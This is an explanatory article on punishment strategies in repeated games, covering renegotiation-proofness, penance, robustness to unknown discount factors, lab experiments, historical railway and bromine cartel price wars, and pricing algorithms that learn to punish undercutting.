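Batch testing also lacks the anytime test's lasting protection against false alarms. An honest player can fail any batch by bad luck, so if the agreement requires everyone to randomize and the threshold is not too tolerant, a wrongful punishment eventually happens with probability 1. For patient players, the false alarm usually comes so late that it barely reduces their discounted payoffs. Capitaine and colleagues still suggest the anytime test where fairness matters or players dislike risk, because an innocent player would never recover from the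 permanent punishment.

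## Would the players go through with it? Objections and replies

The willingness condition holds when neither player would gain by abandoning a punishment while the other carries on. But players who can talk to each other might abandon it together. In the game with C, D and P, suppose a player has just cheated and the strategies prescribe three rounds of P, at −2 each per round. Both players would rather return to C at once and get 2 each. If they can agree to do so, the punishment never happens, and a player who foresees this has no reason not to cheat.

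Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows the paradox in a game that lasts only two rounds. The best outcome of a round gives each player 4, but either player can gain 1 by cheating. The round also has two Nash equilibria, one worth 3 to each player and one worth 1. The players plan to take the 4 first, then play the better equilibrium if nobody cheated and the worse one otherwise. A cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 later, so patient players comply. But after someone cheats, both players prefer the better equilibrium. If they talk and choose it, the cheater loses nothing later, so the players can no longer get 4 each in the first round.

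Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this objection into a test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the two players a pair of expected average payoffs after each possible history. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these pairs is strictly higher for both players than another. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed the same condition.

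Under this condition, past behaviour can decide which of several futures the players get if they disagree about which is better, but it cannot make them accept one future when both prefer another. Farrell and Maskin describe this as a middle position. If past behaviour had no influence, no threat would work, whereas under subgame perfection, past behaviour can lead players into any equilibrium, however bad for both.

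Mutual punishment fails the test because it leaves both players worse off than the agreed path. When δ is 0.9, each player expects an average payoff of about 0.92 at the start of three rounds of P, compared with 2 on the agreed path. Grim trigger fails for the same reason in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 1 from mutual defection and 2 from mutual cooperation.

### Penance

When Farrell first proposed renegotiation-proofness in 1983, he conjectured that only defection in every round would survive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to a review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). Van Damme disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) by showing that patient players can support any feasible and individually rational outcome with punishments that benefit the punisher.

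The solution is to make the deviator do penance. After player 1 defects, he has to cooperate for one round while player 2 defects, and then both cooperate again. With Ray's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 gets 0 in the penance round and player 2 gets 3. The penance works only if two conditions hold.

- On the agreed path, defecting gains 1 now and costs 2 in the next round, so it does not pay if 2δ ≥ 1.
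- In the penance round, refusing to cooperate also gains 1. The penance then starts again and costs player 1 another 2 in the next round, so refusing does not pay if 2δ ≥ 1.

Player 2 needs no incentive to punish, because defecting is her best reply. She also has no reason to agree to skip the penance, because skipping it would give her 2 in that round instead of 3. The strategies work when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin (1989) report in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that renegotiation does not change the range of δ that supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

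In the game with C, D and P, penance is more demanding. The deviator plays C against D and gets −10, while the victim gets 10.

| | Now | Next round | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept the penance** | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| **Refuse once** | 1 | −10 | 2 |

A deviator who refuses the penance gains 11 now and loses 12 one round later, so he accepts it only if δ is at least 11/12, or about 0.917. Deterring the original deviation is easier, because cheating gains 8 and loses the same 12, which requires a δ of only 2/3. A longer penance is harder to enforce, since L rounds require δᴸ ≥ 11/12. With δ at 0.99, a penance can last at most eight rounds, whereas mutual punishment with P could last 68.

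Three rounds of P needed a δ of only 0.811. If δ is between 0.811 and 0.917, players can cooperate under the threat of P as long as they are certain not to renegotiate the punishment, but a penance round is not credible. How much extra patience a penance requires depends on the game.

| Game | Mutual punishment | Lowest δ | One penance round | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both defect forever | 0.5 | deviator gets 0, victim 3 | 0.5 |
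| Quantity game | both produce high once | 0.6 | deviator gets 3, victim 15 | 0.714 |
| C, D and P | both play P three times | 0.811 | deviator gets −10, victim 10 | 0.917 |

The players need the extra patience to sustain a punishment that the victim wants to carry out. A victim who plays P holds the deviator to 0 but gets nothing for it. She does well by playing D only if the deviator accepts −10 when he could have 1.

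Equalizing the gains from refusing the penance (now 11) and from cheating in the first place (8) can lower the δ required. Farrell and Maskin assume that players can check one another's coin tosses afterwards. In that case the victim can play D with probability 5/8 and P with probability 3/8 during the penance round. The deviator then gets −7.375 on average, and the gain from refusing falls to 8, the same as the gain from cheating. The lowest workable δ falls to about 0.853, and the victim still averages 6.25.

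No renegotiation-proof strategies can support a payoff of 2 each if δ is below about 0.816. Farrell and Maskin's conditions require the victim to average at least 2 in the first round of the harshest punishment, so she must play D at least one time in five. The deviator can then get 0.2 by replying with D, and a punishment worth 0.2 deters cheating only if 10(1 − δ) + 0.2δ ≤ 2.

Penance also does less damage when punishments happen by mistake. One penance round lowers the players' combined payoff by 4, while three rounds of P lower it by 24.

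Rewarding the punisher isn't always enough to make a punishment renegotiation-proof. One punishment in the quantity game gives the innocent firm 5 in the first round and 15 in every later round, while the cheating firm gets −4 and then 3. The innocent firm ends up better off than under the agreement, which pays 10. But both firms would gain by skipping the first round, so they have a reason to renegotiate.

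### Which agreements survive

For patient players, Farrell and Maskin give conditions that cover every two-player game. An agreement that pays v₁ and v₂ is weakly renegotiation-proof if, for each player i, there is a pair of actions with two properties:

- Even with the best reply to the other's action, player i gets less than vᵢ.
- The other player gets at least their own agreed payoff.

After a deviation by player i, the players repeat this pair for t rounds and then return to the agreement. If player i refuses to take part, the t rounds start again. If the other player deviates, player i goes free and the other's penance begins. Let gᵢ be player i's payoff in a penance round and b the highest payoff player i can get in any round. For patient players, the penance is long enough if

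t·gᵢ + b < (t + 1)vᵢ.

In the game with C, D and P this becomes −10t + 10 < 2(t + 1), so one round is enough. Apart from borderline cases, the two properties are also necessary. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) found a mistake in one step of the proof that they are sufficient and corrected it, so the result stands.

The conditions rule out very unequal agreements between firms. Suppose two firms have no production costs and the price is 2 minus their total output, so the highest joint profit is 1. Without renegotiation, patient firms could divide this profit in any way that gives both something. With renegotiation, each firm must get more than 1/9 of it.

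Suppose firm 1 cheats and has to shut down for some rounds while firm 2 serves the whole market. Firm 2 must produce enough to make reopening unattractive to firm 1. If firm 1's agreed share is 1/9, firm 2 has to produce 4/3, which earns it exactly the 8/9 it gets under the agreement. To punish a firm with an even smaller share, firm 2 would have to produce even more and earn less than under the agreement, so it would prefer to forgive firm 1.

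If the firms compete on price, each needs about 32% of the joint profit. The cheating firm can slightly undercut any fixed price and earn almost as much as the punisher would have, so the punisher has to choose prices at random.

In a few games, only the one-round equilibrium passes the test. One is a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same object. Players who take turns winning would average 1/2 each, while the one-round equilibrium gives them 1/3. But whatever mixture a punisher uses, the other player's best reply earns at least as much as the punisher can. So neither can hold the other below an equal share without also accepting less, and only the payoff of 1/3 each passes the test. Such games are exceptions. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost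 every two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that passes the test if the players are patient.

The test also rules out agreements that nobody should want. In Example 2, patient players could sustain payoffs of 0.5 each even though 1 each was available, but only 1 each is renegotiation-proof. The prisoners with the temperature dials all receive the same payoff, so they always agree on which future is better. If the test is extended to a hundred players, no punishment survives and the only possible temperature is 30 degrees.

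### How convincing is the test?

Weak renegotiation-proofness compares only futures that belong to the same equilibrium. Defecting forever in the prisoner's dilemma satisfies this condition, because the payoffs are the same after every history. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strong version, in which no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium may be better for both players after any history. The strong version is more convincing, but some games have no equilibrium that satisfies it.

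Ray objects that a set of equilibria can pass the weak test even if players who expected to play one of them from tomorrow on could support something better for both today. He also shows that renegotiation can make cooperation break down periodically. In his example, a lender can punish a borrower who defaults by insisting on a less profitable project. The lender earns the same from either project, so she gains nothing by forgiving the default.

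The more rounds remain, the larger the loans this threat can support. Eventually the loans exceed what the bad project can absorb. Insisting on the bad project would then mean a smaller loan, which would hurt the lender too. Both sides would agree to use the good project, so the threat disappears and the loan one round earlier falls back to its original size. With still more rounds to go, the process starts over.

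The renegotiation objection depends on what happens when a player proposes to call off a punishment. If the proposal carries no penalty and the other player accepts anything better for both, punishments that hurt both players fail. But players could treat the proposal as an offence and follow it with play that hurts the proposer and rewards the other player for refusing. Renegotiation-proofness rules out this response by assumption.

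### When nobody knows δ exactly

The calculations so far treat δ as a number that all the players know. In practice it may depend on guesses about how long a relationship will last, and the members of a government or a firm may differ in their patience. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* therefore studies strategies that do not depend on its exact value. A Blackwell equilibrium is a single set of strategies that is subgame perfect for all values of δ above some threshold, even if those values differ between players. David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962 for decisions by a single person.

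Punishments with a fixed length and specified actions easily meet this requirement, because a length that works for one δ also works for every higher δ. Friedman's punishment, a return to a stage-game equilibrium, also keeps working as δ rises.

The players only need to know a lower limit for δ. If they are sure it is at least 0.9, they can choose any length from three to six rounds of P. If they are sure only that it is at least 0.85, five and six rounds are too long. Three rounds are safe over the widest range of δ, so players who are uncertain about patience have a reason to choose the shortest punishment that still deters.

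A random ending can be robust too. If a public draw ends the punishment with probability 1/4 after each round of P, the strategies work for every δ of at least 0.8. Only the value of the punishment changes with δ. It is 0, the minmax payoff, when δ is 0.8, and about 0.77 when δ is 0.9. To hold a deviator to exactly 0 at every δ, the players would have to adjust the probability to each δ.

Punishers who have to randomize are harder to keep in line when nobody can check their coin tosses. Suppose the victim mixes D and P during a penance, getting 10 from D and 0 from P. If the deviator can check her coin toss, she needs no compensation for playing P, because she would be punished for ignoring the toss. If he can't, she will mix only if she is indifferent, so playing P has to bring her extra later payoffs worth exactly 10 today, and setting those payoffs requires knowing δ. The penance that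 works from δ = 0.853 therefore needs either visible coin tosses or a known δ. The plain penance requires neither, but works only from δ = 11/12.

Another way to avoid randomizing is to approximate a mixture with a fixed sequence of actions, so that everyone can see a deviation immediately. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) does this for a repeated game between a sender and a receiver of messages. The resulting strategies are renegotiation-proof except for an arbitrarily small error.

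Giving up exact indifference makes little difference as long as players see one another's actions, but it is more restrictive when they see only noisy public signals. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* proves that in almost all games with such signals and no public random draw, players must always either choose their actions without randomizing or play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

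The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a good signal appears with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. Very patient players who never randomize can average at most 1 each in a symmetric outcome. If they sometimes defect at random, they can average about 1.04, because a second defection changes the signal's probability much more than the first and is therefore easier to detect. But they can get the extra 0.04 only if they know δ precisely.

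The restriction is most severe when players see only private signals that are independent given the actions. The only Blackwell equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is then defection in every round. Players cannot tell whether an opponent has seen a signal that should trigger punishment, so the opponent will act on the signal only if punishing and forgiving yield exactly the same payoff, which again requires a known δ.

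### When small gains don't matter

A subgame-perfect equilibrium assumes that players act on every gain, however small. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* uses fixed-length punishments, during which deviations go unpunished. These punishments rely on players ignoring gains of up to ε in their average payoff.

The paper answers Borgs and colleagues, who argued in 2010 that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is probably intractable. It gives an efficient method for finding one when the players are programs with limited computing power, assuming secure public-key encryption exists. A punishment phase of fixed length suits such players because each can work out from past actions when the phase ends. A program that has lost the secret seed it needs to punish plays a default action until the phase ends.

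Let r be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the stage game. Let m be the number of rounds from the deviation until the punishers have finished exchanging encrypted messages, and let L be the length of the punishment that follows. A player who ignores the plan gains at most r in each of these rounds, so the average payoff rises by no more than

(1 − δ)·r·(L + m).

The theorem requires a δ high enough to make this at most ε/3. The punishment is short only relative to the players' patience, and can last for thousands of rounds. It has to be long enough that a player who deviates at every opportunity averages almost nothing, so its length L grows in proportion to 1/ε and to the m rounds in which the deviator still does well.

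The game with C, D and P illustrates what the approximation leaves out. If the victim punishes alone by playing P and the deviator replies with D, the deviator gets 0 and the victim gets −1, although the victim could get 1 by playing D. The table gives the shortest punishment that makes a single deviation unprofitable and how much each player could gain in average payoffs.

| δ | Rounds of punishment | Victim's gain from refusing to punish | Gain from cheating once if nobody punished |
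|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The victim's gain from not punishing and the deviator's gain from cheating both look negligible when δ is close to 1, but only because an average payoff spreads them over a very long future. Measured in today's payoffs, the victim gives up almost 10 by punishing, more than the 8 that tempted the deviator. Players who would ignore a loss of almost 10 would also ignore a gain of 8, so they wouldn't cheat once even if nobody punished them.

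The punishment does prevent repeated cheating. A player who cheated in every round without consequences would get 10 per round instead of 2. If five rounds at 0 follow each deviation, the average falls to about 1.7. The limit-of-means criterion had the same effect, since a single gain didn't count there either. This also means that checking one departure at a time is no longer enough, because many gains that are each too small to matter can add up to a large one. The proof therefore has to consider players who deviate every time the agreed path resumes.

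Whether the approximation is reasonable depends on why players overlook small gains. If a better strategy is hard to find, they may well stay with the plan. But refusing to punish takes no search in this game, since the victim only has to play D. With the restart rule, a δ of 0.99 and three rounds of P, no player can gain by deviating alone, so the approximation gives up real credibility for simplicity. It also doesn't answer the objection about renegotiation, because both players would still gain by skipping a punishment that gives them 0 and −1 and returning to 2 each.

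## How long people, firms and pricing algorithms punish

When a threat of punishment works perfectly, nobody has to carry it out, so we can't observe how long the punishment would have lasted. Two people who cooperate in every round might be relying on grim trigger, a three-round punishment or no threat at all. Evidence on how long punishments last therefore comes from cases where cooperation broke down, either on its own or because a researcher disrupted it.

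### Experiments with random errors

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most sessions, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players saw what their partner did but not whether it was intended. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, which serves as δ. Otherwise, everyone moved on to a new partner.

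A player who cooperated gave up 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. With a benefit of 3 and an error rate of 1/8, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated in 32% of rounds. With larger benefits, cooperation can be an equilibrium, and subjects cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds.

Fudenberg and colleagues began with a list of 20 strategies, dropped those that hardly anyone seemed to use, and estimated how common the other 11 were in each subject's last four games. The table groups their estimates by how long each strategy punishes.

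| Benefit to partner | Error rate | One round | Two rounds | Permanently | Never | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 25% | 6% | 26% | 0% | 43% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 9% | 18% | 53% | 3% | 17% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 31% | 13% | 37% | 0% | 19% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 36% | 15% | 20% | 6% | 23% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 70% | 8% | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| 8 | none | 14% | 15% | 31% | 24% | 16% |

Uncooperative subjects always defected, or defected first and then copied their partner.

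As the benefit rises from 4 to 8 with an error rate of 1/8, permanent punishment becomes less common and one-round punishment more common. This is consistent with the deterrence condition, since each lost round hurts a deviator more when cooperation is worth more, so fewer rounds are enough. If we ignore errors, a benefit of 4 requires two rounds of mutual defection, and a benefit of 5 or 8 requires only one. With errors, according to Fudenberg and colleagues, one round is enough only at a benefit of 8. Even at that benefit, a fifth of the subjects punished for longer than deterrence requires.

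But the list had no punishment lengths between two rounds and forever, and the games lasted about eight rounds on average, so a subject who would have forgiven after four rounds probably counts as punishing permanently. The experiment therefore can't detect punishments of three to six rounds, the lengths that work in the game with C, D and P.

Many subjects also waited before punishing. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, 60% to 63% of subjects used lenient strategies, which overlook a first defection. With a benefit of 8, subjects kept cooperating after their partner's first defection in 66% of cases when the error rate was 1/8, compared with 42% when there were no errors. When asked afterwards, many said they had attributed the first defection to chance.

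Waiting for a second defection before retaliating reduces the risk of punishing errors, but it weakens the threat. One of the most popular strategies, "tit-for-two-tats", defects only after two defections in a row. A partner can exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating, so it is not an equilibrium in any version of the game. A lenient form of grim trigger, which defects forever after two bad rounds in a row, is an equilibrium when the benefit is 8 and the error rate is 1/8. Like the rare but severe price wars in the cartel models, its very harsh punishment follows only strong evidence. Only about 5% of subjects used it in that version, while 20% used tit-for-two-tats.

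People rarely use the punishments that theorists like best. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", a player cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. This is the restart rule with a punishment length of one, and it is an equilibrium at a benefit of 8. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used it, and had suspected beforehand that people would find it odd to cooperate right after mutual defection. Retaliating for two rounds, whatever happens during them, did not reach a significant share either.

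Subjects who punished briefly usually stopped once their partner cooperated, as the victim does in a penance. But a penance also requires the defector to accept the punishment, and a tit-for-tat player who has defected by mistake responds to it with another defection. Two such players can end up taking turns to defect.

People appear to use simpler strategies in games without errors. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette estimated in 2011 that always defecting and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the behaviour in their experiment. Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed those data and others with their longer list of strategies. Strategies that depend on at most the previous round made up 76% of the total without errors, compared with 33% with errors. Part of this difference may come from the method, since researchers cannot observe how a pair would punish if neither player ever defects.

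The shares also depend on how the experimenter implements future rounds. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that subjects who expect longer interactions defect more and use grim trigger less, even when the discount rate is the same, although in theory only δ should matter. On its *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* page, the open-science organization FORRT lists one replication of the 2012 experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

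None of these experiments tests the willingness condition, because punishing in a prisoner's dilemma does not lower the punisher's payoff in that round. A test would need an action like P, which does lower it, and would need to vary how many rounds of P the players face.

### Price wars on the railways

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast when such cartels were still legal. Its manager, Albert Fink, set an official price and paid people to count the wagons that left Chicago. The members therefore knew how much each railway shipped but not whether any of them had secretly cut its price.

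Porter's *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983) tested whether prices between 1880 and 1886 switched between a cooperative and a competitive level, as the Green–Porter model implies, and rejected the hypothesis that they never did. Porter first used newspaper reports to identify the price-war weeks, and then inferred them from prices and quantities with a statistical model. According to Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, the inferred wars fit the data better and take up about 28% of the 328 weeks. The cooperative price was about 70% higher than the price during a war.

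In the accompanying lecture, Ellison counts between 8 and 11 wars, averaging roughly 8 to 11 weeks each. His study, *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994), allows the chance of a war next week to depend on whether there is one now. The estimates he gives in the lecture imply that a war had about a 7% chance of ending each week, for an average length of about 14 weeks, and that cooperation had just under a 3% chance of breaking down each week. So the wars were limited in length and came in unbroken stretches. These estimates don't show whether the railways had fixed the length in advance, because the statistical model assumes the same chance of ending in every week of a war, and 11 wars are too few to check that assumption.

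If the wars were punishments, they should follow signs of cheating. Ellison found that they were somewhat more likely after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, but the effect was too weak to deter anyone. He estimated that a railway could have gained about 10% in market share by cheating, while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points. Perhaps Fink reacted too rarely, and the members did cheat. Ellison found some evidence of secret price cuts, which should never happen in the Green–Porter model. Or perhaps Fink used a better signal that isn't in the data, or the wars began a little earlier than the official prices suggest.

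Other explanations need no punishment. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, find that unexpected shocks in the commodity market set off the unstable periods. This fits a cartel that mistakes bad luck for cheating, but it equally fits one that falls apart when conditions change. *The JEC Revisited* points to the railways' heavy debts. A cartel of express companies in the same period, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns. A firm that may soon go bankrupt behaves like a player with a low δ, and even permanent punishment may not deter it.

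Prices can even fall and recover in regular cycles without any breach. The economist Michael Noel collected prices twice a day from 22 petrol stations in Toronto. According to Ellison, prices jumped, fell as the stations undercut one another, and jumped again about a week later. On a chart, each fall could look like a short price war. Perth had similar cycles. A new rule disrupted them in 2001 by making stations announce their prices a day ahead, but they returned within four months.

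### Six price wars over bromine

In price data, a punishment phase looks much the same as the collapse and repair of a cartel. Telling them apart requires knowing what the firms intended. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, could find this out for the bromine industry because the letters and contracts of the producers who fixed prices before the First World War have survived. She identifies six price wars and judges the main cause of each.

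| Years | Length in weeks | Total fall in price | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | 22 | 6% | bargaining |
| 1888 | 12 | 4% | suspected cheating |
| 1891–92 | 82 | 39% | bargaining |
| 1902 | 6 | 43% | suspected cheating |
| 1903 | 21 | none | bargaining |
| 1905–08 | 201 | 57% | bargaining |

The wars over suspected cheating, the only ones that resemble the Green–Porter model, took up 18 of the 344 weeks. Levenstein calls them short and mild. The 1902 price drop of 43% is hard to call mild, but even then the price stayed above her estimate of the one-round equilibrium price. In a later article, *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion* (1997), she finds that the industry's wars were generally milder than the optimal punishments of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, in which firms sell more than they would in a one-round equilibrium.

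Neither of these wars seems to have run for a set number of weeks. In 1888, German producers believed that American firms were exporting to Europe against their agreement. In 1902, two distributors expected the Dow Chemical Company to undercut them because it had signed contracts with their competitors. Apparently nobody had meant to cheat, and the fighting stopped after the firms wrote to each other and promised not to undercut. The firms seem to have negotiated an end to the punishment rather than served it out. This supports the renegotiation objection only weakly, because they were clearing up a misunderstanding and had no real offence to forgive.

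The longest war did start with a real offence: Dow had secretly exported to Europe after agreeing not to. In 1905 the German producers retaliated by offering bromides in New York at half the going price. Although this could be called a punishment, it ended after almost four years with a new agreement that gave Dow better terms, rather than a return to the old one. Herbert Dow, the company's founder, wrote that by the Germans' rules, a firm that could win a share of the market in a fight was entitled to the same share in the truce. Each side therefore gained by holding out, whereas a punishment phase is supposed to make the deviator want to get it over with.

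Threats had the most effect when no price war followed. In 1896 Dow's predecessor, the Midland Chemical Company, wanted to sell more than the cartel allowed. Its distributors said they had 800,000 pounds of bromine in storage and would put it on the market if Midland refused to cooperate. Midland had somebody inspect the books, and its treasurer warned that the company would come out of a fight "with feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken". Midland then signed a contract for 200,000 pounds a year, although it could produce more than 350,000. The pool had no price war in 11 years, so nobody knows how long the threatened one would have lasted.

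When war in 1914 left the Germans unable to retaliate, Dow raised its price within days without asking them, for the first time since 1908. The prospect of punishment had evidently restrained it somewhat. By then, though, the partners no longer relied on price wars in practice. Instead, a firm suspected of cheating paid money into the other side's account, and chemists analysed bromides found on the wrong continent to identify the maker.

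### Algorithms that learn to set prices

Researchers can stop a pricing algorithm from learning, force it to cut its price and watch what its rival does, so they don't have to wait for a breach or search for old letters.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and co-authors simulated a market in which two pricing programs competed using Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how well each price has worked in each situation, usually picks the price with the best record, and sometimes tries another at random. The two programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the one-round equilibrium price. When the researchers made one of them undercut for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both then returned gradually to the old level. This looked like a limited punishment that the programs had learned on their own.

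The length and shape of the response vary with the setting. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), the programs also observe demand changing from round to round. After a forced price cut, prices drop quickly, often to the competitive level, and stay low for a long time until they reach what the paper calls a "restart point" and jump back. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) tests whether people hand their pricing over to a program that learned to punish for just one round. The program charges the monopoly price as long as both firms did so in the previous round, and responds to a deviation with the one-round equilibrium price. Such a program could sustain collusion with the shortest punishment possible. The same rule written by hand would give a competitor the same reason to comply.

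To test whether these responses deter deviation, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) switched off learning and calculated the most profitable way to deviate from each pair's agreement. Undercutting for one round, as in the 2020 test, was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average. The paper concludes that prices stay high because the programs never try the deviations that would be profitable.

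The one-shot deviation principle helps to explain how both results can hold. It requires that no single departure be profitable after *any* history, while the standard test checks only one departure, on the agreed path. In the game with C, D and P, an opponent who answers cheating with three rounds of P but has no restart rule would pass this test when δ is 0.9, because a player who cheats once and then joins in by playing P is worse off. But a player who cheats and then plays D for those three rounds still gains. The restart rule would remove that gain, but nothing in particular leads a learning program to discover it.

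Programs that have stopped experimenting may keep prices high without any threat of punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses Q-learning among any number of firms and shows that prices can settle at a high level and stay there once experimentation ends. It describes a distinction between genuine collusion, which rests on rewards and punishments, and spurious collusion, in which the programs fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive results come from too little experimentation. The distinction matters for regulators because more experimentation would remove spurious collusion but might leave a credible punishment intact.

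The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) gives further reasons for caution. In one study it covers, Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. In another, collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a market. The review also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It is also unclear whether these results carry over to pricing agents built on language models, which don't start with an empty table.

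Data from real pricing software suggest another way that firms can reach high prices. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay recorded the hourly prices of seven allergy drugs at five online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers could change their prices at any time, while the others mostly followed a daily or weekly schedule. According to Ellison's slides, the fast retailers took more than 36 hours to react to price changes by two slower ones, and they charged less. In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow firm knows that a fast one will undercut whatever price it sets, so it gains little by starting low. Both firms end up charging more than the one-round equilibrium price. The fast firm responds to its rival in every period, but the model has no punishment phase.
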